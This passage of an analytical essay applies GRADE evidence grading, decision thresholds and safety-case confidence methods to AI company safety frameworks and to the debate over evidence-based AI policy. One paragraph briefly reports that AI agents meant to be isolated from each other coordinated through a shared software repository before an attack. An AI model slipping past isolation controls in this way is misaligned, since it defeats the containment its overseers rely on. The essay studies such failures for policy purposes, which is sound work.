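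A bias in that direction could one day justify a higher rating, which GRADE allows when an effect appears in spite of the likely bias. Suppose a company's reported incidents fell from 30 to 20 in a year in which it doubled the share it detects. Better detection should have raised the count, so the true fall must be larger than the reported one, two thirds instead of one third. So far, there has been no such fall.

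Studies of injuries in other industries have proper comparison groups, but they can't raise the rating much. Schünemann and colleagues describe a panel that used trials in seasonal influenza to judge treatments for avian influenza. The panel lowered the rating of this evidence two levels for indirectness, from high to low. A factory or hospital surely differs from an AI company by at least as much as one type of influenza differs from another. Even a flawless randomized trial from another industry would therefore rate no higher than low for this question, and an observational study would rate very low.

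No AI company has caused a catastrophe, so there is no direct evidence, and an evaluator might reasonably leave the rating blank. They could instead use surrogate outcomes. Schünemann and colleagues lower the rating by one level if the surrogate is close to the real outcome in the causal chain and by two if it is far away. For heart attacks, hardened arteries are close and the body's handling of calcium and phosphate is far away. For a biological attack, a filter that blocks laboratory instructions is fairly close, and a well-written threshold is far away.

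The biosecurity experts' estimate of what two protections would achieve doesn't improve the rating, because it rests on opinion.

The overall rating can't be higher than the lowest rating for any outcome that is critical to the decision. One of those outcomes is rated very low, so the overall rating is too, and more evidence about commitments won't raise it. A very low rating means that we don't know the size of the effect, or even whether there is one, so it doesn't show that frameworks fail.

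### Where GRADE helps

A table with a separate rating for each outcome makes it harder to credit a good result to the wrong outcome. The moderate rating for clearer commitments applies only to that outcome and isn't averaged with the others. A company that claims its framework prevents catastrophes therefore has to defend the rating for catastrophe.

A GRADE table also makes it easier to see the gaps between what researchers measured and what matters. If someone had drawn one up for the heart drugs in 1986, it might have had a well-supported rating for suppressing extra heartbeats but no rating for deaths. Doctors could still have prescribed the drugs, but they would have known they were assuming that suppressing extra heartbeats would prevent deaths.

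AI policy has few comparable practices. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) cites GRADE as an example of the more mature methods other fields use to decide which evidence is credible enough for policy. The International Scientific Report on AI, however, which Bommasani considers the best synthesis available, relies on its expert authors to choose high-quality sources. The GRADE Working Group describes its vision as better decisions "across all sectors", so it does not object in principle to wider use.

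### Most evidence on real harm ends at "very low"

GRADE starts non-randomized evidence at "low", one level above the bottom, so a single serious fault drops it to "very low". GRADE therefore can't rank frameworks by how much harm they prevent, because the evidence for the best and the worst would both be rated "very low". Comparing two frameworks directly would require even more data than comparing one framework with no framework.

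The ratings also discard information. Under GRADE, a successful attack test and a good grade from readers might both rate very low as evidence about harm, even though the attack test should change an evaluator's mind much more.

Public health researchers often face this problem because they can seldom randomize a tax or a law. Rehfuess and Akl (2013), in *Current experience with applying the GRADE approach to public health interventions*, found that GRADE's principles suited the field but suggested changes to how it grades evidence. Montgomery and colleagues cite a comparison of 24 reviews of complex interventions with 16 reviews of simple ones, in which no outcome in the complex group had evidence rated "high". They also report a worry that such ratings might steer governments away from important policies.

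One response has been to let appraisers start some non-randomized studies at "high" if they assess them with ROBINS-I, a tool that covers seven kinds of bias in 34 questions. This change makes the reasons for the final rating clearer, but Montgomery and colleagues expect the rating to be the same, because appraisers will mark the studies down for the faults that ROBINS-I reveals.

Another is to distinguish between better and worse observational studies. A one-off survey and a long series of measurements before and after a policy (an interrupted time series) both normally start at a low rating, although the series is much better evidence of cause. In *Challenges in applying the GRADE approach in public health guidelines*, Hilton Boon, Thomson and colleagues (2021) propose working out when an interrupted time series deserves a moderate rating. They say the GRADE Working Group has wanted a method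 for this since it began, but nobody has provided a clear one.

Montgomery and colleagues' most useful suggestion for AI may be to look for a dose-response relationship, with thoroughness of implementation as the dose. They would consider a higher rating if studies with better implementation found larger effects. For instance, if incidents fell most in the teams that applied a framework most fully, the difference would be hard to attribute to the company's wealth, which all its teams share. But an auditor would have to record each team's adherence, and the teams that followed the framework might have had fewer incidents because they were more careful anyway.

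None of these changes would raise the rating on catastrophe much, because they concern how to treat comparative studies and there are none. Hilton Boon and colleagues mention Bayesian decision theory as another approach worth exploring, which would at least let an evaluator use weak evidence in proportion to its strength. GRADE also keeps certainty separate from the strength of a recommendation, so a very low rating doesn't by itself rule out acting.

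### Evidence about how a safeguard works

Engineers often trust a safeguard because they understand how it works. For example, a model running on a test machine with no internet connection can't upload a malicious package to a public repository, and we don't need a randomized trial to know that. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists seven families of evidence that developers use to argue that a system is safe, including formal proofs and explanations of mechanism. These two don't fit easily into GRADE, which bases its initial rating on whether a study was randomized.

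GRADE doesn't exclude such evidence altogether. Schünemann and colleagues allow that laboratory results can be high-quality evidence when they bear closely on the decision. If tests show that a common bacterium resists one antibiotic and not another, doctors can choose the second without waiting for a trial. Similarly, a test showing that a network connection is closed might be high-quality evidence about a particular kind of break-in, but it would provide little evidence about a framework as a whole.

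Some philosophers, including Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) in *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?*, want to go further. They argue that to establish that one thing causes another, we need to establish both that the two are correlated and that a mechanism connects them and can account for the correlation. On this view, reviewers should assess studies of mechanisms alongside comparative studies, and check both for bias.

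The main objection is that people easily believe they understand a mechanism when they know only part of it. The philosopher Jeremy Howick has used the heart drugs as an example. Something similar happened in AI before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to isolate agents from one another, which would have prevented them from cooperating, but the agents communicated through a shared software repository.

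Jones and colleagues reply that studies of mechanisms should not be ranked as a class below comparative studies, because they can use any design, including randomized trials. If the question were whether a framework reduces harm, for example, a trial that switches a filter on and off would be a study of a mechanism. They also argue that the two kinds of study tend to have different biases, so each can expose errors in the other. Comparing companies can show that a plausible safeguard makes no difference. When companies do differ, studying the safeguard can show whether it could have caused the difference.

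Another objection is that more kinds of evidence give industry more chances to pick what suits it. Jones and colleagues think mechanistic studies may be less exposed to this, because industry often doesn't fund them. That is doubtful for AI safeguards. Anthropic, for example, itself tested whether its classifiers would have blocked its past incidents, and outsiders rarely have the access to repeat such work.

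The International Agency for Research on Cancer guards against selective evidence through its review procedure. It searches the literature and also invites anyone to submit studies. Separate groups then review studies of people, animals and mechanisms, and each rates its own evidence before they all meet to classify the substance. An AI review could divide the work in the same way, with one group comparing companies, another examining how safeguards fail and a third reviewing incidents.

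Evidential Pluralism wouldn't make frameworks look better supported than they do under GRADE, because it requires a correlation as well as a mechanism, and high confidence that further research won't overturn the conclusion. The evidence about real harm doesn't include a reliable correlation. The approach would be more useful for a single safeguard with a well-understood mechanism.

#### Splitting the question into steps

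Reviewers can also grade a long causal chain one step at a time. Montgomery and colleagues describe how US experts approached screening children for excess weight. If no study followed children from screening to better health, the experts could ask whether weight programmes reduced weight and whether that reduction improved health. Montgomery and colleagues would judge how well such steps fit together separately from the GRADE rating.

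Parrott, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *An abductive inferential system approach to weight of evidence syntheses*, used a related method to study whether smoke from burning waste at US military bases had caused lung disease. Nobody had measured individual soldiers' exposure, and it can't be measured now. The researchers therefore asked separate questions, such as whether the air contained toxic substances and whether civilians who breathed similar pollution had more lung disease. Evidence that would have been indirect for the main question was direct for one of these.

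They concluded that military deployment increased the risk of several lung diseases. A National Academies report in 2020 had found the evidence inadequate. Newer research played a part, but Parrott and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the method.

For a safety framework, reviewers could ask separately whether the framework caused the company to install a safeguard, whether the safeguard stopped attacks, whether attackers failed to find another route, and whether the attacks would otherwise have caused serious harm. They could use internal memos to answer the first question and attack tests to answer the second. Separating the questions lets reviewers include engineering evidence and see which step most needs another study.

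A series of plausible steps can seem more convincing than it is. If each of the four steps independently has a 0.8 probability of holding, the probability that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or 41%. Parrott and colleagues were also trying to establish whether a causal link was plausible, which is a lower standard than showing the size of an effect.

### When the policy changes before the studies finish

Companies can revise their frameworks every few months. Studies of an earlier framework version or model are indirect evidence about a later one. An evaluator who lowered the certainty rating for every revision would never rate the evidence above "very low".

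Schünemann and colleagues sensibly don't mark evidence down for small changes. For example, if a guideline recommends taking the cholesterol drug simvastatin at night instead of in the morning, the trials that established its benefits don't need to be marked down, because the difference is too small to matter. Similarly, an evaluator can keep using a study of Anthropic's classifiers if the new version of the policy leaves the requirement for them unchanged. Dropping the commitment to pause matters more, because it changes what the company must do when its safeguards aren't ready.

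Montgomery and colleagues allow reviewers to assess either a whole bundle of measures or its components. For AI, assessing the components is more practical, because some stay in use after the framework version that introduced them is replaced. For example, researchers could evaluate a rule against internet access during tests by counting attempts to reach outside systems each week, before and after the rule began. This would produce an interrupted time series within months.

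Such a study would still need to use a consistent detection method and account for models becoming more capable, but researchers could realistically answer its question before the policy changes again. The evaluator should date each rating and name the models and policy version it covers, so that readers can tell when it no longer applies.

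## Deciding how strong the evidence must be

Even when the evidence on catastrophe has very low certainty, a regulator has to decide whether to require safety frameworks, and doing nothing counts as a decision. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) separates the strength of the evidence from the decision to act. Under its rule, an organization acts once its confidence that an action is warranted passes a threshold, which it must set in advance based on the stakes and on which mistake would be worse. People follow the same principle when they insure their houses even though they don't expect a fire.

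### From certainty to a recommendation

GRADE has a separate procedure for this step, the Evidence to Decision framework. *The GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) framework* (Moberg, Oxman and colleagues, 2018) describes the version for public health, where certainty is often low and officials have to decide anyway. Along with the certainty of the evidence, a panel considers how serious the problem is, how large the benefits and harms of an option are, and how much the people affected care about them. It also considers cost, fairness, feasibility and whether those involved would accept the option.

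Some of the other items are easier to judge for AI safety frameworks. The frameworks are feasible, since the leading developers already have them. Fairness is a reason to require them, because most victims of a catastrophe would have had no say in building the model. Their cost ranges from a few weeks of writing to monitoring on the scale of OpenAI's.

The panel then makes a strong recommendation if it is confident that the good consequences outweigh the bad, and a conditional one if it is less confident. According to *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025), low certainty should lead to a conditional recommendation except in special circumstances. The panel has to state when a conditional recommendation applies. A World Health Organization panel, for example, recommended women's discussion groups during pregnancy only for rural areas with poor access to health services.

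Officials who decide on a policy have more options than a panel that advises them. Moberg and colleagues list adopting the policy fully, adopting it while measuring its impact, running a pilot, adopting it only in some settings, postponing the decision and rejecting the policy. Adopting the policy while measuring its impact suits AI safety frameworks best because it can produce the comparisons that are now missing, such as a before-and-after study of a ban on internet access during tests.

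#### When weak evidence can support a strong recommendation

GRADE recognizes five special circumstances. The medical examples in the table come from *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023). The AI examples are only illustrations.

| Situation | Medical example | Strong recommendation | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life in danger, weak evidence of benefit | An antiviral drug for avian influenza | For the treatment | Stronger filters on a model that may help people make biological weapons |
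| Weak evidence that two options work equally well, good evidence that one is safer or cheaper | Antibiotics instead of surgery for a stomach lymphoma | For the safer or cheaper option | The cheaper of two monitoring systems |
| Uncertain benefit, well-established harm | A drug combination for lung scarring | Against the treatment | A filter that blocks hospitals' security work and may not stop attackers |
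| Good evidence that two options work equally well, weak evidence that one is harmful | Newer blood thinners in pregnancy | Against the possibly harmful option | Publishing a model's weights when controlled access would serve users as well |
| Modest benefit, weak evidence of catastrophic harm | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer | Against the treatment | Releasing a model that may be able to carry out major cyberattacks |

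Supporters of safety frameworks would cite the rows on danger to life and catastrophic harm. But patients with avian influenza were already in grave danger, so the panel doubted only the drug. Experts disagree about both the danger from AI and the remedy. A panel that relies on either exception for AI should therefore justify its estimate of the danger separately, because otherwise it assumes much of what it needs to show.

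Medical panels often make strong recommendations without this kind of justification. In eight Irish national guidelines, Chong and colleagues found that 96 of 151 strong recommendations rested on low or very low certainty evidence or on no studies. None of the guidelines named any of the five situations. Among the recommendations that had some evidence, the researchers could later match about seven in ten to one of the situations, usually danger to life.

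Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) were much stricter in *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, accepting only 66 of 354 strong recommendations based on weak evidence in American heart and cancer guidelines. The Irish guidelines dealt more with emergencies, which may explain part of the difference, but the categories also leave room for interpretation.

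When the evidence was weak, panels that described their approach as consensus-based were more likely than evidence-based panels to make an unjustified strong recommendation. Their odds of doing so were 2.6 times as high in the heart guidelines and 5.1 times as high in the cancer guidelines. AI policy relies heavily on expert consensus, so it probably runs the same risk.

### Working out the break-even point

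A calculation can show how much certainty a particular decision needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's models have a 0.5% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is

0.005 × $100 billion = $500 million a year

Suppose a risk has an expected loss of $500 million a year. A framework that costs $50 million a year pays for itself if it removes at least 10% of that risk. An evaluator therefore needs evidence that shows whether the effect is above or below 10%, and doesn't need to know whether it is 25% or 40%.

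Suppose the framework is equally likely to work, removing 30% of the risk, or to fail, removing none. On average it removes 15%, worth $75 million, so it is worth adopting even though there is an even chance that it achieves nothing. It remains worth adopting as long as the probability that it works is above one in three, because at one in three the average reduction is 10%, which is the break-even point.

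The next table applies the opening section's invented likelihood ratios for a grade from readers and a test by skilled attackers. The last column assumes that the framework also gives false reassurance, so the company takes more chances and the risk rises by 10%.

| Finding | Probability that the framework works | Average value per year | Worth $50 million? | Worth it with false reassurance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
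| Failed attack test | 27% | $41 million | No | No |
| Poor grade | 33% | $50 million | Breaks even | No |
| No new evidence | 50% | $75 million | Yes | No |
| Good grade | 57% | $86 million | Yes | No |
| Passed attack test | 78% | $117 million | Yes | Yes |

Without false reassurance, the grade can't improve the decision, because a good grade supports what the evaluator would have done anyway and a poor one leaves the choice evenly balanced. The attack test can improve the decision, because if the framework fails, the company avoids wasting $50 million. Averaged over both possible results, the test is worth $5 million for one year's decision. But waiting a year for the result would cost $25 million in expected benefit, so the company should adopt the framework and test it at the same time.

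False reassurance changes the answer considerably. A framework that works now leaves 1.10 × 0.70 = 77% of the original risk, which is a net gain of $65 million after its cost. One that fails raises the risk by 10%, for a loss of $100 million including the cost. The probability *p* that it works must then satisfy

65*p* = 100(1 − *p*), which gives *p* ≈ 61%

The required probability has risen from 33% to 61%, and a good grade is no longer enough. This calculation leaves out any benefits from the extra risk-taking, such as releasing a useful model earlier. Even so, an evaluator should ask what a company or regulator would stop doing because a framework exists.

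The estimate of the danger matters at least as much as the evidence about the framework. If the yearly probability of catastrophe were 0.05%, the framework would have to remove all of the risk to justify its cost, but at 5% it would have to remove only 1% of it. People who disagree about whether to require frameworks may therefore agree about how well they work. The MIT panel's estimate for catastrophe from dangerous capabilities comes to almost 5% a year, but that was for the whole world, not one company.

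The answer also depends on who pays for the harm. A company that would go bankrupt after covering a tenth of the harm has an expected loss of $50 million a year. To break even for its shareholders, a $50 million framework would have to remove all of the risk, although it would need to remove only 10% to break even for society.

EU law requires regulators to weigh a measure's burden against its benefit. According to *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), a measure is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit. The word "clearly" gives regulators some room, so a framework that probably removes 8% of the risk when it needs to remove 10% might still pass.

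### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, saying that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He also asked a group of academics for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) replied that policy should rest on evidence, but that this includes simulations, attack tests and comparisons with earlier technologies as well as harm that has already happened. They point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. Because the present evidence is limited, they also want policies that generate more of it.

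Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that demanding too much evidence leads governments to neglect some risks altogether. They criticize a 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 co-authors arguing that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt highly committal policies. They note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for years. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

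The article's critics object that it didn't disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies. They don't accuse everyone who asks for evidence of acting in bad faith. The ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't show that its argument is wrong.

Their better argument is that the available evidence depends on what companies choose to disclose and what researchers can measure. Lawyers advise firms not to write down dangers that an opponent could later use in court. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth. Nine successes in a row can't rule out a failure rate as high as 28% per launch, by the calculation used earlier for company-years.

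#### Fifteen ways to get more evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. They accept that limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, such as a ban on certain uses. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing knowledge.

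They propose 15 goals. Nine would have developers register their models or document things like risk assessments, security, computing resources and procedures for shutting a model down. One would make these documents available to the public and regulators, and another would let courts compare a developer's practices with those of its peers. The other four are government institutes to study the risks, labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and reports of serious incidents.

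Bommasani and colleagues also recommend more disclosure, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, and they use the tobacco industry as a warning too. So the two sides agree that governments should act now to obtain evidence, and that evidence isn't limited to observed harm. Cotra's proposal for outside investigators who produce new evidence would fit either side's programme.

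Researchers still disagree about how long governments should wait before restricting what companies can build or release. Bommasani and colleagues would focus on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people already face from tools such as search engines. Casper and colleagues reply that any forecast of marginal risk will be partly speculative, so a government that waits for a firm estimate may never act. Waiting for scientists to agree is also difficult. Bommasani pointed out in 2025 that AI policy lacked the kind of established process for forming a scientific consensus that climate science has.

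Safety frameworks involve both process and substantive regulation. A duty to publish a framework is process regulation and needs little evidence to justify it. In the break-even example, a publication duty costing $1 million a year would pay for itself by removing 0.2% of the risk. A duty to halt development at a given threshold is substantive and could cost billions, so it needs much stronger evidence.

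Casper and colleagues may be too relaxed about process rules, though. They treat the downside of registration as little more than extra paperwork, but registration can also falsely reassure people. A disclosure rule can produce very little evidence, as New York City's law on hiring tools did when employers could decide whether it applied to them.

### Making the developer prove safety

So far the question has been how much evidence a regulator needs before acting. The precautionary principle, as *Regulating AI* (2026) describes it, instead shifts the burden of proof to those who promote a technology. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) contrasts AI with aviation on who bears this burden, and observes that people generally assume an AI deployment is valid until something goes wrong. It argues that whoever deploys a system should have to show that it remains valid.

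Who bears the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. When certainty is very low, a company can release its model if critics have to prove danger, but not if the company has to prove safety.

A company can try to meet this burden with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Operators of aircraft, railways and nuclear plants have long written them. The company breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. Lee and colleagues propose that the developer build the case, a government body or accredited third party check it, and a registry keep the approved versions.

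Safety cases are harder to write for AI than for aircraft. Aircraft designers work to a specification, while AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. A supplier may also update the model without telling the business that uses it, and the original safety case may then no longer apply.

#### How sure the argument makes us

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to measure confidence in a safety case with a method called Assurance 2.0. In their example, the claim is that deploying a model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Part of the argument is that the company could detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. This requires monitoring to detect the attack within a day, staff to revise the safety case promptly, and managers to follow the emergency procedure.

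For illustration, the researchers gave these three claims probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. If the claims are independent and every assumption that connects them is certain, the probability that all three hold is

0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.43

A more cautious method is to add up the doubts, 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.7, which shows only that the probability is at least 0.3. This method doesn't require the claims to be independent.

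This small fragment has seven components, including the connecting assumptions. To be 95% confident in the whole, one would have to be about 99.3% confident in each, because 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. A complete case has many more components. Barrett and colleagues note that separate arguments for the same claim could help. If two independent arguments each have a 0.8 probability of establishing a claim, the probability that at least one succeeds is 0.96, but a shared mistake would undo much of that gain.

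Even 95% confidence may be too little for a catastrophe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safety case puts the yearly risk at 0.1%, but that the risk is 4% if the argument is wrong. The overall risk is then

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 4% ≈ 0.3%

This is three times the 0.1% given in the safety case, and about two thirds of it comes from the possibility that the argument is mistaken. A decision-maker who relies on the 0.1% alone will badly underestimate the danger.

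It is also unclear where the probabilities should come from. Barrett and colleagues tried a Delphi panel of 50 simulated experts, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in different roles. The panel estimated a 67% probability that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down. Its estimates varied by only a few points over ten runs, so the method is repeatable, but copies of one model probably share most of their errors.

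Safety specialists tend to distrust such numbers. The paper cites interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. The creators of Assurance 2.0 advise using its results mainly for comparison. In the example above, raising the weakest claim from 0.6 to 0.9 would increase the total from 43% to 65%, while raising the emergency procedure from 0.8 to 0.9 would increase it only to 49%. The company should therefore work on its monitoring, even if it doesn't trust the totals.

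#### An author who wants the answer to be yes

The people who write a safety case usually work for the company that wants to release the model. They may look for evidence that supports the conclusion and neglect evidence that would refute it. For example, they might choose a test of hacking skill that the model is likely to fail. The structure of the argument doesn't prevent this, and a tidy diagram can make biased evidence more persuasive.

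Barrett and colleagues accept that this will happen and propose to offset it by having other people, first inside the company and then outside it, look for defeaters. These are reasons to doubt a claim, its evidence or the link between them. The people making the claim have to answer each defeater or record it as a remaining doubt. The paper compares this to a trial, where nobody expects the defence lawyer to be impartial because a prosecutor argues the other side. In one case it cites, outside reviewers found that a missile defence system could launch by accident.

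As a further protection, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* suggests that whoever writes a governance document should state at the time what evidence will show compliance and why it will be enough. A company that had committed to a hard test in advance would find it more difficult to substitute an easy one.

Opposing biases can cancel out only if the challengers can see the evidence and someone independent makes the decision. A trial meets both conditions, because a prosecutor can compel witnesses to testify and the judge or jury works for neither side. METR could not compel testimony when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October, and at OpenAI the company's own leadership makes the decision.
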